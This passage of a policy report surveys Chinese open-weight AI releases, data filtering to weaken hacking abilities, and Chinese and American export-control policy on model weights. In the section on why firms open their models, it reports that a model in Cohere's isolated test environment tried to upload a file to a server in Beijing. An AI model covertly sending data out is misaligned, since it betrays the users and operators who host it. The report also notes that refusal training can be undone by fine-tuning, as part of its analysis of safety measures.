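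Some developers that opened a model in 2025 did not open their next one. Baidu offered ERNIE 5.0 only as a service when it announced the model in November. In December, Tencent sold access to Hunyuan 2.0, a 406-billion-parameter model, through its cloud. According to Dataconomy (2025), it promised to open "related technologies and models" later.

### Models above a trillion parameters, 2026

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, sixteen months after V3. Fortune (2026) reports that it has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. Z.ai had released GLM-5, with 744 billion parameters, in February. By the beginning of July, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model in the world by some of the measures Transpacifica consulted.

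GLM-5.2 did not keep that position for long. On 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which it said had 2.8 trillion parameters, though Fortune reported 2.7 trillion that day. News reports immediately called K3 an open-weight model, but nobody could download it yet. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) showed a countdown to 27 July. Moonshot then published the weights with a technical report and parts of its infrastructure. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, these parts included fast routines for the model's main computations and tools for running large numbers of AI agents. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot described how it had collected the training data but did not release the data, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch.

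Moonshot repeated this sequence in the autumn with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's weights are public, though several reports left this unclear because they appeared when Moonshot had only promised to release them. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* dates the start of the paid service to 23 October and reports that the weights went up on Hugging Face on a Wednesday, which matches Moonshot's deadline of 4 November. The model again has about 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active, and accepts text, images and video.

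Moonshot released each of these models openly eleven or twelve days after launch, so American laboratories could study its best model before a better one replaced it. Meta took more than nine weeks to release Muse Spark 1.2 openly, and by then it was selling a better model.

Tencent released Hy4 preview, an unfinished version of its next model, on 28 August. The Indian Express' *China's Tencent releases new open-source AI model for coding, research tasks* gives its size as 770 billion parameters, about 49 billion of them active. Tencent admits in *Hy4 Preview* that the model spends too long on complex tasks and checks its work too often. The company wrote that it preferred to release the model early and hear about problems, as it had with the previous generation. The finished Hy4 came out on 4 November, the same day as the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

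Few people can run the largest of these models themselves. Even in a format that stores each parameter in half a byte, 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, nearly all the memory of a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Most users will use such models through a hosting company. Size is much less of an obstacle for government institutes and large AI companies, which can afford the machines and are the observers who matter most in the contest between the two countries.

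### ByteDance and Alibaba's closed flagships

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has offered its strongest language models through Doubao and its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Its open release of August 2025, Seed-OSS-36B, is useful to researchers, partly because ByteDance included a base version trained without artificially generated instructions. But the model has only 36 billion parameters, so researchers can learn little from it about the company's best work. In July 2026, Transpacifica listed ByteDance's top products as closed. An observer who looked only at downloadable Chinese models would therefore miss almost all the work of one of the country's largest AI developers.

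Alibaba is harder to classify as open or closed. It released Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, after a limited preview that TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) dates to 11 November. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, and customers can use it only through Alibaba's apps and API. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* reports that 71 billion parameters are active for each token and that Alibaba had published neither a technical report nor a model card. The company promised smaller open-weight Qwen4 models "soon" but did not give sizes, licences or dates.

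Sources disagree about when Alibaba stopped opening its top Qwen models. Stan (2026) wrote in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that earlier Qwen flagships had been open. Transpacifica wrote that Alibaba first closed its top model in the spring of 2026. Others have described the whole Max line, the top tier of the Qwen series, as closed since Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025.

The model records mostly support the last account. Alibaba never published the weights of Qwen2.5-Max. Qwen3-Max, a September 2025 model with more than a trillion parameters, was not open either, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. Neither was Qwen3.7-Max in 2026, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. But Alibaba released weights for Qwen3.8-Max within a week of presenting it on 2 August 2026, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports.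 In its notes on the downloadable version, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, Qwen describes this as the first time it had brought "a Qwen-Max-class model to open release".

Stan's account is therefore right about the model that Qwen4-Max replaced but wrong about the earlier ones. Alibaba opened one model in the Max series and then went back to keeping them closed. However, in April 2025 Alibaba called the open Qwen3-235B-A22B its flagship and reported better results for it than for Qwen2.5-Max, so its best model was downloadable for about five months. Alibaba seems to have decided case by case, so its decision about Qwen4-Max is weak evidence of a new policy.

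Even the exception was partial, because the downloadable Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B handles only text and always reasons at length before answering, while the hosted Qwen3.8-Max also accepts images and has built-in tools. Someone who tests the downloadable model learns most of what the flagship can do in writing and programming, but nothing about how it handles images.

### Why firms open their models

Liang Wenfeng gave the fullest explanation in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He said that a lead based on secrecy would not last in a fast-moving field, and that DeepSeek's real advantage was what its staff learned while building its models. He thought the company lost little by publishing and earned respect that helped it attract talented people. DeepSeek could take this approach more easily than most companies because a hedge fund financed it.

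Justin Wong, an engineer at Moonshot, was franker about publicity. He wrote after the release of Kimi K2 that the first reason for opening it was to make a name, because a closed K2 would have received a small fraction of the attention. Within a day, volunteers had adapted the model to Apple computers and compressed it for smaller machines, which Moonshot lacked the staff to do. Wong also thought that openness enforced honesty, because outsiders with the weights must be able to reproduce the published results, so a developer can't inflate them with hidden tricks behind an API. Meta's trouble with Llama 4 lends this argument some support.

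A company without offices or salespeople abroad can also reach foreign customers this way. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that open licences, low prices and the option to run K2 on their own machines would help Moonshot win developers worldwide. The last of these matters because many foreign businesses will not send their data to a server in China but may accept a Chinese model on a server they control. They still have to be careful. Stan recounts that the Canadian company Cohere ran the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in an isolated test environment and reported that the model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. Cohere could notice the attempt because it controlled the machine.

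Scarce computing power may also have encouraged Chinese firms to publish weights. Liang said in 2024 that American restrictions on chips troubled DeepSeek more than any lack of money. A firm with too few chips to serve users worldwide can release an open model and let other companies host it on their own hardware. The shortage had not ended by November 2026, when TechNode reported limits on DeepSeek's chat service that the company attributed to its capacity. Firms have seldom given this reason for publishing weights, however, and it is an inference from their circumstances.

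Competition at home probably did the most to spread the practice. After R1, a Chinese company that charged for a similar or weaker model had to give customers a reason to pay. Alibaba had another reason to release open models, because customers who adopt Qwen may rent its cloud to run it. Its notes on the open Qwen3.8 model recommend the paid API for easier integration. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told its cloud conference in September 2025 that he wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era, a free system that everyone else builds on. Even then, his plan did not require Alibaba to give away its best model, Qwen3-Max, which it launched as a closed model at the same conference.

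### Why firms close them

Yoon predicted in March 2025 that Chinese companies would come under the same pressure as American ones to restrict access so they could protect their work and earn money from it. The licences of 2026 partly support her prediction. Metro Libre reports that anyone who sells Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot. The K2 licence had only required large users to display a credit. Meta chose the same threshold for Muse Spark Open. Vercel, which gives software developers access to many models, notes that the licence of the open Qwen3.8 also restricts large model providers. These firms still publish the weights, but they want a share of what cloud companies earn from them.

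Firms also cite misuse, since a developer cannot cut off an attacker who has the weights. Ding and Anderson quote Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who said that models were approaching the point where their abilities in cyberattack and biology could do real harm.

Alibaba has not given a clear public reason for closing Qwen4-Max. Transpacifica attributed Alibaba's earlier closures to business strategy, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing their best models during the same period. The same reasoning applies in November. Alibaba says it removed material on attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training data. Tencent and Moonshot took similar steps and then released their weights. If the removal works, the risk of misuse is a weaker reason to keep the model closed. The draft export controls from October might be another reason, since they could cover the most advanced models.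 But they were open for comment and not in force, and Moonshot and Tencent published large models three weeks after they appeared. Revenue seems the most likely main motive, though nobody outside Alibaba can be sure.

### Weaker hacking abilities by design

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept the general programming material. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the company did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". For Hy4, Tencent filtered out content on writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), reverse engineering and penetration testing (specialists breaking into a system to find its weaknesses), according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained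 with limited cybersecurity data*. Alibaba kept data on finding and repairing flaws.

Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson report that it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August. Such a review protects possible victims without necessarily weakening the model, so the released version may still be a good indication of what Z.ai can build.

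Ding and Anderson present the reductions as a response to the government's export proposal. The dates make it doubtful that this fully explains Moonshot's case. The company announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft appeared, and it must have chosen the training material earlier. It may have expected such rules, because the Ministry of Commerce had discussed limits with other developers by July. It may also have shared the general alarm about AI-driven attacks over the summer.

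Moonshot also published a comparison that shows how much such a change can hide. On its internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81.0 per cent of the problems. A similar version without the safety measures solved 90.5 per cent, so the public model failed twice as often. Nobody outside the company has confirmed either figure, and Moonshot had some interest in showing that its precautions worked. Still, the comparison implies that Moonshot had a more capable version at the time of the release, which foreign testers cannot examine by downloading K3.1 Pro.

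Holding the weights does not solve this problem. If a developer only trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, the model keeps the ability, and an observer can often bring it out by fine-tuning. If the developer left the dangerous material out of the training data, the model has less ability to bring out. The observer would have to teach it the missing skills, and the result would depend partly on the observer's data and expertise. Meanwhile, the developer still has the material it left out, the computers and the staff, and can train a version that includes the material whenever it wishes.

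The reduction is far from complete. K3.1 Pro still did better on Moonshot's test than its predecessor, since a good programmer already knows much of what a hacker needs. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing the material was a good balance of cost and effect but that no existing method eliminates the risk. Tests of the download accurately show what criminals could do with it, but they set only a lower limit on what Moonshot, Tencent or a Chinese state body working with them could build. The filtering affects only cyberattack, one of the subjects that governments most want to measure, so results in mathematics or ordinary programming should be less distorted.

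### The record in November 2026

The table follows the one for American developers and leaves out Baidu, MiniMax and Xiaomi. Four of its six companies give away the most capable model they offer. Of the six American developers, only Nvidia clearly did so, though Thinking Machines Lab may have too. Alibaba's best open model, Qwen3.8, came out a little over three months before Qwen4-Max. Its open models will stay one generation behind unless the smaller Qwen4 models it has promised turn out to be stronger than Qwen3.8. The gap between ByteDance's best open model and its best model overall is much wider.

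| Developer | Most capable model on offer | Strongest open-weight model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (16 November 2026), closed | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (August 2026), text only | TechNode; Qwen |
| ByteDance | Its top models, closed (as of July 2026) | Seed-OSS-36B (as of August 2025) | Transpacifica for the closed models |
| DeepSeek | V4 series (from April 2026), open-weight | The same series | Transpacifica; Fortune |
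| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (23 October 2026), open-weight | The same model (weights from 4 November 2026) | Metro Libre |
| Tencent | Hy4 (4 November 2026), open-weight | The same model | The Straits Times |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (weights from August 2026), open-weight | The same model | Ding and Anderson |

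## What the two governments' documents asked for

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Three months later, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring companies to obtain a licence before sending the weights of the most advanced Chinese models abroad, including by publishing them online. American policy moved in nearly the opposite direction. In 2023 and 2024 officials in Washington studied whether open weights were too dangerous to allow, and in 2025 they began to promote them. None of these documents ordered a company to publish a model, but they show what each government wanted, and the Chinese proposal could change what foreigners can download.

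### Open source in the AI Plus programme

AI Plus is China's programme to spread AI through the economy. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, published on 26 August 2025. The document is one of a type called "opinions", which give ministries and provinces a direction and leave them to work out the measures. Most of it concerns the use of AI in factories, farms, schools and government offices. Its main targets are for the adoption of new smart devices and AI agents, which should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

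Open source gets one short paragraph, alongside others on data, computing power and training for specialists. The State Council wanted support for open-source communities that bring together models, tools and datasets, and ways to evaluate and reward people's contributions. It encouraged universities to give students course credit for open-source contributions and to recognise such contributions when assessing teaching staff. It also called for projects that are open to the world and have international influence.

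The paragraph doesn't require anyone to publish weights or penalize anyone for withholding them. It deals mainly with the people and institutions around the models. *Promoting the Effective Implementation of the "AI Plus" Initiative*, published in September 2025 by the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, helps explain why. It said that Chinese open models had largely caught up with foreign ones, but that China's open-source communities still had fewer developers and less professional influence. Course credit addresses that weakness but would do little to persuade a large company to give away its best model.

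In a separate passage on foreign policy, the State Council called AI an international public good. It asked for AI technologies to be "open-source and accessible" and for help to the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). It also included "security and controllability" in the programme's general requirements, alongside openness and sharing. Concern about control was therefore part of the policy from the start, although the document contained no sign of export licences.

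Local and sectoral plans then added targets. Shanghai Municipal Government's *上海市加强开源体系建设实施方案* (2025), an open-source plan dated 5 December, aims for more than 200 good open-source projects, 100 commercial open-source companies and over three million developers by 2027. It offers vouchers for computing power and models. A national plan for AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, sets the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

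### Did policy cause the open releases?

Chinese companies were giving models away before AI Plus first appeared in the government's annual work report in March 2024. Zhipu and Tsinghua University published ChatGLM-6B in March 2023, and Alibaba and DeepSeek released their first open models later that year. These dates do not fit the view that the documents are why so many Chinese companies gave their models away. According to Science and Technology Daily, the work reports of 2024 and 2025 called for using AI in industry, in consumer products and in new kinds of application. Companies can use closed models for all of these.

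DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, seven months before the State Council's Opinions. Of the seven other developers whose main open releases of 2025 appear in the previous section, four (Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot and Z.ai) had also published theirs before August. Companies were already releasing open models when Premier Li Qiang said at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 that China "actively promotes open source development", as China Daily reported.

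Events after August 2025 are just as hard to reconcile with the claim. Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max without its weights in September, Baidu offered ERNIE 5.0 only as a service in November, and Tencent did the same with Hunyuan 2.0 in December. If the Opinions were an instruction to publish, three of the country's largest technology companies ignored it within four months, and there is no sign that any of them faced consequences.

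The case for policy's influence is stronger if it starts before AI Plus, with China's 2021 Five-Year Plan. The plan already encouraged companies to open their source code, so a manager who proposed publishing a model in 2023 had reason to think that officials would approve. Official speeches can have a similar effect. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the 2026 conference, wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that officials there signalled guidance which companies interpret and may benefit from following. Such approval lowers the political risk of releasing a model, but it does not explain why DeepSeek opened its best model while ByteDance, under the same government, kept its best ones closed.

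The Chinese government also affected open releases by not restricting them. In July 2026 Graham Webster, who publishes the newsletter *Here It Comes* on the Transpacifica site, pointed out that Beijing had the legal means to limit open releases and had not used them. This suggested to him that officials did not consider the risks serious enough to act. The releases of 2023 to 2025 required official tolerance, but the companies' own reasons, such as publicity, customers abroad and competition at home after R1, more easily explain why they chose to make them. The Opinions endorsed a practice that companies had already begun, and may have made it more respectable to continue.

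### From encouragement to licences, July to October 2026

In early July 2026 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings with AI companies about limiting foreign access to their models. According to Webster's account of the story, the companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and they discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. Two of the sources said that the scope was still under discussion and that limits might apply only to future models. It was unclear whether or when the limits would take effect.

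Webster suggested watching for a developer that stopped publishing its top model, or an open model with limits that the government had required. By November observers had seen something like both. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, and Moonshot and Tencent published models with weaker hacking abilities. But no public document shows that the government required any of these decisions, and Alibaba had a commercial reason for its decision.

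Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, about two weeks after the Reuters story. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he said that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency systems to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. He objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint Chinese officials often make about American export controls.

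Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in the DigiChina forum that the commitment to open source was notable because many people expected Chinese companies to abandon open source as training became more expensive and the models more dangerous. But she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out that Xi had mentioned "loss of control" specifically in relation to AI, which she had not known him to do before. She thought it unclear whether the reported export limits came from worries about safety or about foreigners acquiring Chinese know-how.

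Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) reported that the National Development and Reform Commission (the planning ministry) and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on the day of the speech. Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists the plan's eight initiatives, including sharing an open-source ecosystem. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Xi encouraged open source without conditions in the speech, while the planning ministry tied sharing to compliance systems. The standards body also began drafting rules for how companies release and reuse open models.

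Xi and the planning ministry were a little closer than their wording on open source suggests. Xi attached no condition to his sentence about open source, but he devoted the next passage to risk and control. The ministry's term "compliance" can mean anything from checking a licence to a security review, so the ministry was not necessarily announcing restrictions by using it. The term did show that part of the government already saw open release as subject to rules.

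On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry jointly issued *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement 48. It proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, the list of technologies that companies may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. The public had until 15 November to comment. In the accompanying questions and answers, CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), MOFCOM's spokesperson defended the AI items by arguing that AI must stay safe and under human control, and that China encourages open source and sharing. Both arguments repeat phrases from Xi's speech almost word for word, so the officials who drafted the controls evidently did not think they were contradicting him.

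### What the draft would control

China has kept this catalogue since 2001, and in recent years has used it mainly for rare earths, magnets and battery materials. It has touched on AI before. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms to the list in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok. Companies may not export technologies listed as prohibited, and need a licence to export those listed as restricted.

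Of the 40 proposed additions, 23 concern AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six prohibitions and 17 restrictions among these 23. The item that matters most for open models restricts the "core technology" of a large model, meaning its weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture design, and methods for making training and use more efficient.

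A model falls under this item if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the top ten in the world when the company exports it.

ChinaTalk notes that the number of operations is the same as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in a Californian law. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October 2026, so at first this condition would not apply to any of them. But ChinaTalk, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, found four Chinese models above the limit of two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen3.8. Most large Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which need less computation for their size, so they reach a limit on size sooner than a limit on operations.

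However, developers choose the number of parameters and could stop just below two trillion. The condition will also apply to more models as models get larger. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models of five to ten trillion parameters. The ministry says it will remove technologies from the list when they are no longer advanced, but two trillion could become an ordinary size before it does so.

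The top-ten condition is the vaguest. The draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, but names none of them. These evaluations may rank a model by overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency "or others". Rankings often disagree, as ChinaTalk points out, and a fairly weak model could qualify because it is cheap and many people use it. In practice this gives officials a good deal of discretion.

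Other items depend on training data. The draft would prohibit the export of models that companies trained on China's "core data" and offer as a service, and would require a licence for those trained on "important data". The cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Straits Times treats data and size as a single test, under which a two-trillion-parameter model would need a licence only if it had also been trained on important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal and the American law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), treat them as separate items. ChinaTalk also reads each of the three conditions as sufficient on its own. The lawyers' reading is more reliable because it follows the draft item by item.

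The draft would prohibit exporting AI technology that writes and alters malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or central government systems. Technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities would need a licence if it meets certain benchmarks. It is unclear when a general model with strong programming skills would count as such a technology, and this uncertainty alone gives developers a reason to weaken a model's hacking abilities before publishing it.

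### Exemptions, automatic licences and registration

The two ministries made several exceptions for AI. The controls don't cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Nobody has to apply for a licence for Kimi K3 or the open version of Qwen3.8, because their weights are on the internet. The exemption covers only what a company has published, so Moonshot's unpublished training code for K3 would still be subject to control.

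A model that is not yet public needs a different exception, because putting its weights online exports the technology. The ministry proposes an automatic licence for this case. The spokesperson described the procedure with a phrase that means roughly "report and export at once", which Global Times translates as exports proceeding upon registration. According to Akin's summary, automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies, so a company could not use one to publish something on the prohibited list.

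The rule does not cover services, because the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a foreign customer uses an API, app or website, the weights stay where they are. They cross the border if the developer installs the model on a computer abroad, even one the developer owns.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft | Source |
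|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Export, with an automatic licence | CCTV News |
| Gives the weights to one foreign customer | Export, with an ordinary licence | Jincheng Tongda & Neal |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available | CCTV News |
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No technology export | CCTV News |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No technology export, but "lightweight" lacks a detailed definition | Jincheng Tongda & Neal |

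An ordinary licence takes much longer than an automatic one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) explains the existing procedure. Before serious negotiations with a foreign buyer, the exporter asks the local commerce bureau for a letter of intent, which can take 30 working days. After signing the contract, it applies for the licence, which can take another 15. Together the two steps can take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations. Moonshot published the weights of each of its last two flagship models less than two weeks after launch, and it had no foreign buyer to sign a contract with. The ordinary procedure doesn't suit open releases, so they depend on the automatic licence.

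These licences are still proposals, but one part of Announcement 48 took effect on the day it appeared. Until the new catalogue comes into force, companies must register exports of the listed technologies beforehand, including exports already under way. This applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license technology for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case that the ministry specifies. On the form, they must give the recipient, the country, the technology, its intended use and its expected price. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with a similar interim register.

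It is unclear whether a company must register an open release. An open licence permits people abroad to use Chinese technology, which fits the second case, but it has no particular recipient and no price. ChinaTalk noticed that the form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, and suspects that this refers to open-sourcing. Companies have to judge for themselves whether a technology is covered. On 20 November, Akin still described the range of activities that require registration as unsettled.

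The clearest evidence comes from state media. According to the technology site ITHome, Yuyuan Tantian, an online account of China's state broadcaster, wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered since the announcement and had completed their open-sourcing and overseas licensing. If this is accurate, companies were registering open releases, and the procedure took less than a week. Yuyuan Tantian did not name the models or say whether they met any of the three conditions. Its post also served to calm fears about the new rules, so confirmation from the two companies would make the claim more reliable.

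### Three models under the draft

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, is the simplest case. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters, so it is above the size limit regardless of what its training required or how it ranks. Under the finished rule, Moonshot could sell API access from its Chinese servers without a licence. It would file for an automatic licence before uploading the weights, which would be exempt once public. Foreign laboratories could then download and study the model as they do now. Under the interim rule, Moonshot probably had to register before it published the weights on 4 November, but there is no public record of whether it did.

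Moonshot might also want to use its unpublished software to help a foreign cloud company run the model faster. That software could count as core technology, and the exemption for the weights would not cover it. Moonshot might then need an ordinary licence to provide this help, even if it needed none for the model.

A smaller Chinese model, for example one with 800 billion parameters trained using far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, could come under the rule only through a top-ten ranking. But the draft's condition depends on the ranking at the time of export, and a model that nobody outside the company has used yet has no public ranking. If the company publishes the weights on launch day, the condition may not apply. By the time outsiders have ranked the model, its weights are public and therefore exempt.

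The result is different if the company first sells the model as a service for a week or two, as Moonshot does. In that time, testing organisations can rank the model, and it may enter the top ten for usage or programming. The company would then need a licence to publish the same weights it could have published freely on the first day. The final text may close this gap, for example by letting officials estimate a model's rank. Until then, a cautious company would apply for a licence anyway, because an automatic one takes little effort to get. A company that gives the weights privately to a foreign bank cannot get an automatic licence and would have to follow the ordinary procedure.

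Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, so it is also above the size limit. Alibaba offers it only through its apps and API, and the draft would not restrict those sales as long as the model runs in China. If Alibaba ran the model in one of its own data centres in another country, it would be exporting the weights and could get an automatic licence. Alibaba would need an ordinary licence to install the model on a foreign customer's machines.

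Alibaba therefore has the least paperwork if it keeps the model closed and in China, which is also how foreigners learn the least. As long as automatic licences work as the ministry describes, the difference in paperwork is small and would be unlikely to decide whether a company publishes. The difference would grow if officials began to ask questions before granting licences.

### Record-keeping, or a valve that Beijing can shut

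The Chinese government presents all this as routine. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) argues that every state may control technology exports, that most AI technology can still be exported freely, and that foreign commentators ignore the exceptions. Events in the first weeks support this view. Moonshot and Tencent both published the weights of large models on 4 November, 19 days after the announcement. One of those models was well above the size limit, and Beijing could have objected but apparently did not.

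In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Catherine Thorbecke argues that the proposal is a warning that Beijing can shut off the flow of models, though it is not doing so now. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the change was "more than routine maintenance", because it covers industries in which China has a growing lead. Some developers outside China depend on these models. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, a government-supported model that was Japan's largest when it appeared in March 2026, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's main national model uses Qwen.

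The two readings are compatible. The rule as drafted is mild, and it could remain so for years. But a Chinese company can now publish a model without asking the Ministry of Commerce. Under the new catalogue, it would have to file first if the model is large or highly ranked. Officials could then stop a release without a new law, by delaying the automatic licence or deciding that a certain kind of model does not qualify for one.

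Even then they could not take back anything already public. Rakuten would keep DeepSeek V3 and an American laboratory would keep its copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but neither would get the next model. Beijing also could not easily use open releases to favour its friends. The ministry promises easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July, but anyone can download public weights, whatever their country has signed. A government can choose which countries receive a model only when the transfer is private, so one that wanted to choose would have to discourage open releases.

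The rule was not final in the autumn of 2026. Global Times reported on 17 November that the consultation had closed. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a note dated 1 December from the Korean law firm Yulchon, says that the final scope is still to come, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's note of 3 December calls the announcement a consultation draft. Neither mentions a final catalogue, but law firms sometimes write such notes well before the date they carry, so the two may not reflect the position in December. For now, companies must register but do not need any of the proposed licences.

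### American policy on open weights

The United States considered controls on model weights before China did. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported its findings on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1.

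The NTIA judged open models by their "marginal risk", the risk they add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Open weights also had benefits that closed models lacked, because more researchers could examine them and small companies could adapt them. The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting the open models then available. It recommended that the government collect evidence about new models, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to restrict the weights of more capable models if the risks grew.

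In May 2024, Commercial Times' *美擬限AI大模型出口中俄* relayed a Reuters report that the US government was considering export limits on the most advanced closed models, to keep them from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. At the time, American companies could sell such models to almost anyone. Officials considered using the training-compute threshold in Biden's order to decide which models to cover.

In January 2025, the US government issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It was mainly a rule about who could buy advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies from the United States and a group of close allies had an exception. The rule did not cover models with published weights. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, since there was little point in restricting a model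 when a better one was free to download.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. It said the framework would burden American companies and offend friendly countries. Even if the control on weights had survived, it would have changed little for Chinese observers. American companies had no plans to send the weights of their best closed models to China, and the control did not stop them from publishing weights or answering queries through an API.

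The American rule and the Chinese draft both use the figure of 10²⁶ operations, and neither covers what is already public. American export law let a company publish the weights of a new model without a licence of any kind, whereas the Chinese draft would require it to file first.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 actively encouraged open models. It argued that they help start-ups, businesses with sensitive data and academic researchers, and that they could become a global standard. It concluded that the United States needed leading open models founded on what it called American values. The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models, as the State Council's Opinions did a month later. The plan's measures were mostly indirect: cheaper access to computing power for start-ups and universities, a public research programme with shared computers, and efforts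 to get small businesses to use open models.

OpenAI released gpt-oss less than two weeks after the plan, but as with AI Plus in China, it would be a mistake to credit the policy. OpenAI had announced its open model in March and then postponed it twice, so the plan cannot have caused the release, though it may have made the timing attractive. Despite the official encouragement, Meta later launched Muse Spark as a closed model, and OpenAI kept its later flagships closed. This evidence suggests that neither government could do much to persuade a company to release its best model openly.

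The plan also called for CAISI, the government's testing body, to evaluate Chinese models, including for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's positions. Americans can do this much more thoroughly when Chinese companies publish their weights. Yet some politicians wanted to keep these models out of the country. Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban the import of AI technology from China.

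The argument resumed in 2026 and was more intense. Sacks wrote in the DigiChina forum that Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July caused a "firestorm" among American policymakers, and Homeland Security Newswire described months of debate in Washington about whether to ban or restrict Chinese models. In August, Zuckerberg publicly opposed limits on Americans' access to foreign open models. In October, The Straits Times listed possible American sanctions among the uncertainties facing Chinese AI companies.

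The proposals differ a good deal in how much they would limit what the United States could learn about Chinese models. A rule that keeps the models off government computers, or out of banks and power stations, would still let laboratories download and test them. A general ban on importing the weights could make that work illegal for anyone without special permission. Researchers in Europe, Japan and Singapore could still get the models, so mainly Americans would learn less about them.

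It is also unknown how Washington would react if an American company wanted to publish its best model, because, as Webster observed in July, the leading American developers do not offer those models openly. He thought the export controls around Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models suggested the government might step in, but he was not sure.

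## How far downloadable models stand from each country's best

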